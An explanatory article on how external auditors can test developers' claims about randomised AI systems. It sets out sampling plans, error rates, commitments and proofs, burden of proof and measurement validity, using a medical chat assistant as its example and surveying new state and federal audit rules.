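# Checking developers' compliance claims about randomised AI systems by external audit

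## What an outside audit of a randomised AI system has to establish

In an external audit of an AI system, someone outside the company that built it checks a claim the company makes about how the system behaves. The developer supplies evidence for the claim, but the auditor does not assume that the developer is honest. The auditor, who may be a regulator or a private firm, decides whether to accept the claim, and usually has less computing power, money and knowledge of the system than the developer. Computer scientists who study such exchanges call the developer the prover and the auditor the verifier.

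Many AI systems draw random numbers as they work. A chat assistant typically does so at every word, so it can give different answers to the same question, even when the same person asks twice. This makes it harder to test the system by simply trying it and seeing whether it works.

Suppose a developer claims that its chat assistant answers at most 1% of the public's medical questions harmfully. To accept this, an auditor has to establish that the rate of harmful answers is that low on questions like those the public asks, in the system the public uses, and with random numbers that nobody has manipulated. A developer can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, an assistant may do well on textbook questions but badly on the misspelt, incomplete questions that people type.

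### The system as a function of an input and a seed

The core of a chat assistant is a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A further program, the sampler, uses a random number to pick one of them, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The random numbers usually come from a generator that stretches one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same input, seed and arithmetic give the same answer every time. (Arithmetic belongs in that list because computers can round the same sum differently, depending on the hardware and the order of the operations.)

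So one can write the system as a function

y = f(x, r)

where x is the input (the question, with any hidden instructions and earlier conversation), r is the seed and y is the answer. Nothing inside f is random. All the chance lies in the choice of r.

The audit also needs an evaluation rule, a fixed procedure that marks an input and its output as passing or failing. Here "fail" means "harmful". With such a rule, each question has its own failure probability:

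p(x) = the probability, over random seeds r, that f(x, r) fails on question x

The developer's claim concerns the average of p(x) over the questions the public asks, and puts that average at 0.01 or less.

Suppose someone writes that they took a gram of paracetamol an hour ago, still have a headache, and want to know whether to take another gram now. The usual advice for adults is to leave at least four hours between doses. Five runs of an imaginary assistant might go like this:

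| Seed | Gist of the answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait until four hours after the last dose | Pass |
| 2 | Wait, and keep below four grams a day | Pass |
| 3 | Another gram now is fine if you eat something with it | Fail |
| 4 | Wait, and ask a pharmacist if the headache persists | Pass |
| 5 | Wait three more hours | Pass |

An auditor who ran only seed 1 would have judged the assistant safe, while one who ran only seed 3 would have judged the same assistant dangerous. If the assistant fails on this question 20% of the time, a single run still passes with probability 0.80; if it fails 1% of the time, a single run passes with probability 0.99. A pass is therefore only about 1.24 times as likely at the 1% failure rate as at the 20% rate, which makes it almost no evidence (own calculation, assuming a fresh random seed for each run). A failure is stronger evidence, since it is twenty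 times as likely at the 20% rate, but it does not refute the developer's claim either, because a promise of at most 1% already concedes that some answers may be harmful.

The auditor needs fresh seeds, because repeating the run with seed 1 would produce the same answer every time. It also needs many questions, because repeated runs on the paracetamol question measure p(x) for that question alone. An average error rate of 1% can come from an assistant that is wrong once in a hundred runs on every question, or from one that is always wrong on one question in a hundred and never on the others. A user who asks a question that the second assistant always gets wrong would get a wrong answer from the first only about once in a hundred runs.

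### Three uses of randomness

Random numbers enter an audit through the system's own choices, the auditor's selection of test items, and the auditor's challenges. These three uses are easy to confuse, and an audit can fail at any of them.

The system's random choices are part of what the audit tests, so the auditor wants them to be distributed as they are in ordinary use. A developer who controls the seeds can spoil the test without changing the model. If an assistant answers a question harmfully nine times in ten, the developer needs to try ten seeds on average to find one that gives a safe answer (own calculation, again assuming independent seeds).

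An auditor can generalise from a few hundred test questions to the millions that the public asks only if the auditor draws the test questions at random from the population that the claim covers. The generalisation also fails if the developer can predict which questions will be drawn, because it can then correct the assistant's answers to those questions and leave the others unchanged.

A challenge is the auditor's random choice of what to check, which the auditor reveals only after the developer has fixed its evidence. Suppose the developer hands over a log of 10,000 runs, with the question, seed and answer for each. The runs produced 390 harmful answers, but the developer replaced 300 of them with harmless text, so the log shows only 90, a rate of 0.9%. The auditor cannot repeat all 10,000 runs, so it picks 100 entries at random, reruns them with the recorded seeds and compares the results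 with the logged answers. The chance that it misses all 300 forgeries is just under 5%. If the developer had known the 100 picks before writing the log, it could have forged only other entries, and the chance would have been 100% (own calculation, assuming that the auditor can rerun the exact system).

Test questions have to resemble what the public asks. A challenge need not resemble anything, provided that the developer cannot predict it.

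### Errors, commitments and proofs

Any audit that relies on samples can err in two ways. The completeness error is the probability that the audit rejects a true claim. For example, an assistant that meets the 1% standard might, by bad luck, give several harmful answers during the test. The soundness error is the probability that the audit accepts a false claim, whatever the developer does. For example, an assistant with a 3% rate might give no harmful answers during the test.

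A crude rule shows how reducing one error can increase the other. The auditor asks 100 randomly chosen questions, once each, and accepts only if no answer is harmful. An assistant with a true rate of 3% passes with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. But an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1%, whose developer has told the truth, passes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the completeness error is 63% (own calculation, assuming independent questions and seeds). Neither this rule nor any sample of practical size offers much protection against an assistant with a true rate of 1.1%. An audit therefore needs a tolerance gap, written g, between the true rates it must accept and those it must reject. With 1% and 3% as the two limits, g is 2 percentage points.

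The definition of soundness error is demanding because it covers "whatever the developer does". The 5% above accounts only for bad luck. If the developer recognises the auditor's account and routes its questions to a more careful model, the 3% assistant passes every time and the soundness error is 100%, however many questions the auditor asks. Ordinary sampling theory deals only with chance, but an audit must also deal with a developer who may cheat, and it can borrow tools for this from cryptography.

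One such tool is the commitment, a published value that makes any later change to hidden data detectable. For example, the developer can add a long random string to its log, run the result through a hash function (a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint), and publish the fingerprint. An altered log would no longer match it. Without the random string, an outsider could guess the log's contents and check the guess against the fingerprint.

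In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's random challenges. In the standard classroom example, the prover claims that two balls are different colours, one red and one green, to a verifier who is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would guess correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

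A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model it has committed to produced a particular answer from a particular question and seed, without showing the model's weights, the learned numbers that the developer guards as a trade secret. The proof covers only the computation, so the auditor must use other means to determine whether the answer was harmful and whether the question was typical.

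### Who requires or promises such audits

Until 2026, the main American laws on advanced AI relied on developers to report on themselves. According to the law firm Cooley in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), California's and New York's laws and portions of the European Union's AI Act generally require developers to assess how they manage risks and to disclose the results through documents such as risk assessments and incident reports. Cooley treats independent verification as the new element that Illinois has added.

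Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to retain an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Act. These developers are companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

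Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false statements about the developer's compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. How much assurance an audit can give depends heavily on such terms. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain material deviations and describe the audit's methodology. The developer must post a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days.

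The medical claim would fall outside this law because any harm from bad advice about painkillers would be spread over many separate incidents. Illinois defines catastrophic risk by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through a model's help with weapons or its escape from control.

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free not to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also describes the framework as voluntary. The legislature narrowed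 the bill before passing it. An early version would have given developers of certified systems a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over harm, but under the final version an audit is only relevant evidence. An intermediate version defined an audit as a test of whether the AI system meets minimum requirements for safety or reliability, whereas the enacted definition covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

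According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 became law, but according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, it directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible and to report back.

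At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, had agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. The statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the purpose as "to monitor model safety". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline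 for finishing their work.

The accord's own wording is more specific than "monitor model safety". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it as having the external auditor assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is close to California's definition and somewhat similar to the Illinois audit of compliance with a framework the developer wrote. All three direct the auditor first to the company's procedures, but even good procedures do not establish how often the assistant gives a harmful answer. A filter against harmful medical advice may work as its designers intended and still let through 3% when the public was promised 1%. The auditor needs rates even to check the filter properly, because "operating as intended" cannot be tested until someone states what share of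 harmful answers the filter should catch.

The audit provisions in Section 10 of the Illinois Act, the enacted SB 813 and the accord's four commitments set no error rate or sampling method. Illinois refers the auditor to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are still underdeveloped for AI behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, and notes that it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. For now, auditors largely have to choose the numbers themselves. In Illinois they will have to describe their methods in the report, and in California an applicant for designation must tell the agency which metrics and methodologies it proposes to use.

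## Turning a standard into a claim that can be tested

Two honest auditors could check the statement "the assistant is safe for medical questions" and reach opposite verdicts. One might test the assistant on exam questions and the other on messages from worried parents. They might also disagree about whether an answer that leaves out a warning is unsafe, or about how many unsafe answers are too many. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that an audit needs criteria precise enough for the auditor to form "an unambiguous opinion" from the available evidence.

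Lam and colleagues use New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, as their worked example. The audits must report the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Under their criteria, the company must first define the tool, the dataset, the groups and the outcome that counts as selection. The definition of selection matters because two groups might get interviews equally often while one gets far fewer jobs.

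### The parts of the claim

For the chat assistant whose developer promises at most 1% harmful answers, a testable claim could read as follows:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | The version now open to the public, with its usual hidden instructions and settings |
| Input population | Opening messages in which users sought advice on diagnosis or treatment during the three months before the audit, each message counting once |
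| Source of seeds | A new random seed for each run, drawn as the public service draws its own |
| Evaluation rule | An answer fails if it could harm a patient who acted on it; two physicians mark it separately from a written guide, and a third settles disagreements |
| Threshold | At most 1% of answers fail |
| Tolerance gap | 2 percentage points, so the audit must reject a rate of 3% or more |
| Completeness error | At most 5%, for any true rate up to 1% |
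| Soundness error | At most 5%, for any true rate of 3% or more, whatever the developer does |

If the true rate is between 1% and 3%, the audit may accept or reject the claim. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 3%, but much weaker evidence that it is at most 1%. A regulator who wants firm assurance that the rate is at most 1% has to set 1% as the rate at which the audit must reject. Developers then need an assistant with a rate below 1% to be reasonably sure of passing.

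The choice of population can change the result. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July 2026. A third of the questions described emergencies. Xiao and colleagues chose this mix as a stress test and warn that it does not represent what patients ask. ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in 5 of its 150 first-round answers (3.3%), and 4 of the 5 concerned emergencies. If only 5% of real questions were emergencies, and the error rate for each type of question stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 1.35% (own calculation; very rough, because it rests on a single error among the 100 other questions). The same chatbot would then be well below the 3% limit that it exceeded in the study.

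The evaluation rule matters just as much. The failure rate for those 150 answers from ChatGPT-5.5 was 3.3% if failure meant a major safety error, 12.0% if it meant falling short of "clinically acceptable" and 16.7% if it meant missing the top safety score. The rule in the table follows *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, in which Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) called an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. They tested four chatbots from 2024, all since superseded, and found between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe.

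Physicians can apply the same definition differently. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Xiao and colleagues' two physicians practised on 70 separate answers before the team finalised the scoring manual, and they reached 0.91 on major safety errors. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians rating the safety of health advice reached only 0.44 to 0.50. The studies used different kinds of rating, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a written guide and some practice are worthwhile.

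Disagreement also limits how narrow the tolerance gap can be. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) design audits in which the developer marks many answers and the auditor rechecks a few. When the two parties' marks can differ, these methods need a gap more than twice the average disagreement. With a gap of 2 percentage points, the parties would have to disagree on fewer than one answer in a hundred. Couteau and colleagues also stress that a certificate covers only the model and evaluation rule the auditor tested, so a changed model or rule needs a new audit.

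### Four kinds of standard

The claim in the table limits an average, but a standard can take other forms. As before, p(x) is the probability, over random seeds, that the assistant fails on question x.

- An average failure rate limits the mean of p(x) over the population. The running example is of this kind.
- A limit for each input requires p(x) to stay below some figure, say 5%, for every question x.
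- A requirement on every output permits no failure on any question with any seed. A rule that the assistant must never disclose another user's medical records would be one.
- A requirement on the random choice itself concerns the probabilities of the outputs. A housing lottery, for example, must give every applicant the same chance. One draw cannot show a breach, since any applicant may win a fair lottery.

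A limit for each input separates the two assistants compared earlier. Assistant A fails 1% of the time on every question, while B always fails on 1% of questions. Both fail 1% of the time on average, so both meet the developer's claim. With a limit of 5% for each question, A complies and B does not, because p(x) is 100% on the questions B gets wrong. Both would break a rule that allowed no failures.

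An auditor who asks each question once cannot tell A from B, however many questions they draw from a large population, because each answer has a 1% chance of failing with either system. Asking each question twice separates them, because A fails both times on about one question in 10,000 and B on one in 100 (own calculation, assuming independent seeds).

Real chatbots seem to lie between A and B, often closer to B. Xiao and colleagues repeated their questions in new conversations some days later and compared whether the answers were clinically acceptable in each round. Agreement between the rounds, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for ChatGPT-5.5, 0.68 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.59 for Grok 4.1. For an assistant like A, kappa would be close to 0, because a failure in the first round would not help predict a failure in the second.

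Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Without reference material, the models chose an answer that could plausibly cause meaningful harm 12.0% of the time on average. On the 15 worst questions, the rate per question ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%, so those questions accounted for at least a third of all such errors (own calculation). Rewording the prompt may not help either. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical questions.

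Researchers have proposed scores that expose this pattern. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) proposes "worst accuracy", which counts a multiple-choice question as correct only if the model gets it right under every tested ordering of the options. An auditor of a randomised system could vary the seed instead of the ordering. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar measure, Worst@k. The researchers ran a model ten times on each of 74 dental cases, took the lowest score among k of the ten attempts, and averaged these lowest scores over the cases.

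Even with repetition, a question with a 20% failure probability passes ten runs in a row about 11% of the time (own calculation), and no sample can cover every question that people might ask. A more practical version of the standard would allow at most 0.1% of questions to have a failure probability above 5%. Under it, A would still comply and B would still fail.

### Who bears the burden of proof

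In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether data contradict a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. They express a requirement as a quantity that is zero or negative when the system complies. In the running example, this quantity is the average failure rate minus 0.01.

The test then has four components. The evidence is the set of marked answers. The decision rule turns that evidence into a verdict, for instance "reject if more than a set number of answers fail". The tolerance is the permitted probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. The statistical model is a set of assumptions about how the evidence arose, here that the auditor drew the questions independently from the stated population and used fresh seeds. Calculating how often the decision rule goes wrong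 requires such assumptions.

Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance passes the developer unless the evidence shows non-compliance, so the burden of proof falls on the auditor. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the developer has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

Suppose the auditor has only 100 marked answers and accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its presumption. If it presumes that the failure rate is at most 1%, it needs at least four failures to reject the claim, because an assistant with a 1% failure rate produces three or more failures about 8% of the time. If it presumes that the rate is 3% or more, it can accept the claim only when there are no failures, because an assistant with a 3% failure rate produces one or none about 19% of the time. An assistant with one, two or three failures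 therefore passes under the first presumption and fails under the second (own calculation, assuming independent questions and seeds).

A presumption of compliance also gives a developer with a bad assistant a reason to hand over fewer answers. An assistant with a true rate of 3% passes 65% of the time when tested on 100 answers and 81% of the time when tested on 50 (own calculation, same assumptions). Cen and Alur see this incentive in Local Law 144. The city's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but do not name the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, employers have reason to release as little data as they can.

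The phrase "statistically significant" causes a second problem, because a significant result can only reject a null hypothesis. If an auditor's null hypothesis is that a hiring tool is fair, more data will not produce a significant result showing that it is fair. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* evaluated chatbots' advice on nerve pain in diabetes, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for ChatGPT to 15.0% for Doubao. A statistical test detected no significant difference between the chatbots, but the researchers warn against reading this as evidence that they are equally safe.

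Cen and Alur leave the choice of presumption to context. A presumption of non-compliance suits the running example, since the developer makes the claim and controls most of the evidence. It disadvantages honest developers when evidence is scarce, because an assistant at exactly 1% will usually fail to produce the required clean run of 100 answers. The choice of presumption matters much less once the sample is large enough to bring both errors below 5%. Cen and Alur treat manipulation by the developer as a separate concern, but the soundness error in the running example has to cover it too.

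### Reducing other criteria to averages

Many criteria that look different from a harm rate can be tested the same way. Couteau and colleagues start from an audit record, which contains an input, the system's output and any other facts needed, such as the correct answer or the user's age group. A yes-or-no rule marks each record 1 or 0, and the average mark is the probability that the rule applies to a randomly drawn record.

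For a harm rate, the rule tests whether the answer is harmful, and for accuracy, whether it is correct. For robustness to spelling mistakes, each record can contain a question and a misspelt copy, and the rule tests whether the system treats them differently. This measures robustness only to the kinds of mistake the auditor generates.

Ratings must first be converted to yes-or-no marks. Suppose physicians rate answers from 0 to 4. For each record, the auditor picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random and gives a mark of 1 if the rating is at least that high and 0 if it is not. An answer rated 3 gets a 1 for three of the four numbers, so its average mark is 3/4. Over many records, the average mark equals the average rating divided by 4.

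Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose the assistant tells 500 of 10,000 users that their infection is 80% likely to be viral. It is calibrated at 80% if about 400 of those 500 infections are viral. The auditor needs two averages: the share of records in which the assistant says 80% (here 5%), and the share in which it says 80% and the infection is viral (4%). The auditor then checks whether the second is 0.8 times the first.

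Comparing two groups takes four probabilities. Suppose a regulator asks whether the assistant gives more harmful answers in Vietnamese than in English:

| Probability that a random question is | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| In Vietnamese | 0.02 |
| In Vietnamese and harmfully answered | 0.0006 |
| In English | 0.90 |
| In English and harmfully answered | 0.009 |

Dividing the second value by the first gives a harm rate of 3% in Vietnamese, and dividing the fourth by the third gives 1% in English. The same method covers statistical parity, a fairness criterion that compares how often a system gives two groups a favourable decision. Another criterion, equalised odds, makes this comparison separately for people with positive and negative true outcomes, so it needs eight probabilities.

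Estimating the harm rate for a rare group takes more samples because dividing by the group's small share of questions magnifies errors. To know the Vietnamese harm rate to within 1 percentage point, the auditor must know the probability that a question is both in Vietnamese and answered harmfully to within 0.0002. For English, the margin is 0.009, or 45 times as large. If the auditor draws from all questions, it needs about 50,000 to collect 1,000 in Vietnamese, but about 1,100 to collect 1,000 in English (own calculation, treating the language shares as known). Couteau and colleagues note that the extra samples are unnecessary if the auditor can draw directly from the rare group.

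The regulator must also decide whether to measure the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. In this example the difference is 2 percentage points, and Vietnamese speakers get harmful answers three times as often. If the rates were 21% and 19%, the difference would still be 2 points, but the ratio would be only about 1.1. Couteau and colleagues call this choice normative, meaning that statistics cannot settle it.

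Some standards cannot be expressed as averages. Cen and Alur give the example of individual fairness, which requires a system to treat any two similar people similarly. A system can violate this standard by treating just two similar people differently, which may leave every average almost unchanged.

### Whether the rate represents the legal standard

A precise claim can still fail to address the law's purpose. A statute that requires safe medical advice is about what happens to patients, but the audit counts answers that physicians mark as harmful. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that anyone who relies on a measurement must justify the conclusion they draw from it. They divide the question into three kinds of validity.

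Construct validity concerns whether a measurement captures what its name suggests. Accuracy, for example, can be a poor measure of safety, so an audit of accuracy alone can record an improvement even when harmful errors increase. When Wind and colleagues replaced a simple search for reference material with a multi-step one, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but errors that could cause meaningful harm also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%.

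A harm rate for single answers also has weaknesses, because patients may leave out symptoms or misread advice. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants who used a chatbot identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their ordinary resources, although the models did well when tested alone. For the running example, the best answer to this objection would be a study of real users over whole conversations, showing that low harm rates accompany sensible decisions about care.

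A test has internal validity if it supports its conclusion at least for the questions and answers it used. A test might lack it because the assistant saw the questions during training or because physicians marked a familiar brand leniently. To rule out these problems, an auditor can use new questions, hide which assistant gave each answer and have a second physician mark each answer independently. Draelos and colleagues hid the chatbots' identities but had only one physician judge the answers to each question, so they could not measure disagreement between physicians.

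External validity is whether the result carries over to actual use. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average over test questions guarantees little unless someone can justify the population it represents. The running example samples recent questions from the public, which largely provides that justification for opening messages. This sampling leaves out follow-up questions, which depend on what the assistant has just said.

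Parts of this demand already appear in official texts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to address their assumptions about what their data measure and represent. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes all three kinds of validity. Mukundan and colleagues would add a "Validity Case", a written argument that links a particular claim to its evidence, its assumptions and the uses it permits. If the evidence supports only a narrower claim, the permitted use must narrow too. For instance, a certificate based on opening messages should include that limitation, and it would not justify advertising the assistant as a replacement for a doctor.

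Some of the objection remains even with good evidence, because a single failure rate counts mild and fatal harms equally. In the study of diabetic nerve pain, 28 of 300 answers were unsafe or potentially unsafe. The researchers classed 10 of these as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as major. The failure rate is 9.3% counting all of them and 2.0% counting only the major ones. A regulator who cares most about severe harm can write a separate claim for it with a lower threshold, though rarer failures take more testing to measure.

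## Testing by repeated runs and choosing the sample size

The simplest audit requires only an account on the developer's public service. The auditor draws questions at random from the population named in the claim, puts each one to the assistant in a new conversation, has physicians mark the answers and counts the failures. The service supplies a fresh seed for every run, but the auditor never sees it. This is called black-box access, which means the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs.

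Sampling the questions is the hard part for an outside auditor, because only the developer has a record of what its users ask. The auditor can collect questions from people who volunteer their chat histories, but the result then covers only questions like theirs. To decide how many questions to ask, the auditor can use long-established formulas, which are reliable if the runs are independent and the assistant responds to the auditor as it would to any other user.

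### Plans that allow no failures

Suppose the auditor accepts the claim only if every answer in the test is harmless. An assistant with failure rate p gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. To hold the soundness error to 5% for every assistant that fails at rate p or more, the auditor needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

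This gives 299 runs for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. When the limit p is small, the number of runs is approximately 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

After 299 runs without a failure, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1%. This means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular assistant complies, which also depends on how many noncompliant assistants developers submit for testing.

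Checking a low limit takes many hours of marking. If two physicians spend two minutes each on every answer, 299 answers take them about 20 hours in total. Three million answers take about 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years (own calculation).

The plan also often fails developers whose claims are true. An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time, half the rate the claim allows, passes with probability 0.995^299, or about 22%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would still fail the audit about one time in four. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the developer promised (own calculation, assuming independent runs).

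### Plans that allow some failures

A larger sample lets the auditor forgive a few failures without letting bad assistants through. The auditor fixes the number of runs n and the number of failures c that it will tolerate. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that an assistant with rate p has c failures or fewer:

P(pass) = the sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Three plans compare as follows (own calculation, assuming a new question and a fresh seed for each run):

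| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at 0.5% | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 5.0% | 0.01% |
| 530 | 9 | over 99.9% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 3,140 | 22 | 95.1% | 4.9% | almost 0 |

The 530-run plan fits the running example, in which the audit must accept rates up to 1% and reject rates of 3% or more. Its completeness error at a true rate of 1% and its soundness error at a true rate of 3% are both 4.3%. A regulator who wants firm assurance that the true rate is below 1% needs the 3,140-run plan, which fails 4.9% of assistants with a true rate of 0.5% and passes 4.9% of those with a true rate of 1%.

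At similar failure rates, halving the tolerance gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. To distinguish a 1% failure rate from 1.1% with a 5% chance of each type of error, the auditor would need about 112,000 runs (own calculation, using the normal approximation).

### Bounds on the failure rate

Besides a verdict, a regulator may want to know how high the true failure rate could be, given the result. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. With 3 failures in 530 runs, the observed rate is 0.57% and the upper bound is about 1.5%.

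Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 5.3 percentage points for 530 runs, so the upper bound for the same result is 5.9%. Planning the running example with Hoeffding's inequality and a cutoff of 2% would require 14,979 runs instead of 530 (own calculation). It requires more runs because the inequality holds even for scores that vary as much as possible, whereas failures at a rate of 1% vary little. Its advantage is that it applies directly to graded scores, such as a physician's rating from 0 to 4 divided by 4.

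Many published evaluations use a third method, which treats the average as normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method understates the uncertainty in small samples. In simulated tests of 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Those simulations covered true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the method does much worse when the true rate is near 1%. If the auditor sees no failures, the interval has zero width, as though the auditor had proved that the assistant never fails. With 100 runs and a true failure rate of 1%, this happens 37% of the time, and the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time (own calculation).

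Bowyer and colleagues prefer the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The extra width is tolerable in an audit because the exact interval keeps the chance of error within the stated limit at every true rate, while the other two can exceed that limit at some rates.

### Sampling questions and repeating runs

An auditor with few questions may be tempted to make up the numbers by asking each one many times. How well this works depends on where the failures lie. Suppose the auditor draws m questions and runs each k times. The overall share of failures then has

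variance = B/m + W/(mk)

Here B is the variance of p(x) across questions, and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures how much the marks vary between runs on the same question. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding runs per question shrinks only the second.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions 30 times each, for 3,000 runs in all. If the assistant fails 1% of the time on every question, B is zero and the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.18 percentage points. If it always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest, W is zero and the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, the same as if the auditor had asked each question once. In this second case, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the sample includes none of the questions the assistant fails, so that all 3,000 runs pass. An auditor who treated those runs as independent would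 then certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%. Asking 3,000 different questions once each would almost certainly have revealed failures (own calculation).

In Xiao and colleagues' repeated test of medical chatbots, agreement between the two rounds was 0.78 for ChatGPT-5.5, which implies that about 78% of the variance lay between questions. If harmful answers recur to the same degree, the 3,000 runs would provide only about as much information as 127 questions asked once each (own calculation, assuming equal failure rates in both rounds).

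Running each question more than once is useful when new questions are expensive. The best number of runs per question is roughly √((cost of a question ÷ cost of a marked run) × (W ÷ B)), where W is the variance between runs of the same question and B is the variance between questions. With 78% of the variance between questions, and a new question costing ten times as much as a marked run, the best number is about two (own calculation). Repeated runs are also useful when the standard limits the failure rate on each question separately.

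*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population and gives formulas for analysing results and planning tests. Anthropic, where Miller worked, recommends generating several answers per question and treating each question's average as one data point, so that 3,000 runs are not counted as 3,000 questions.

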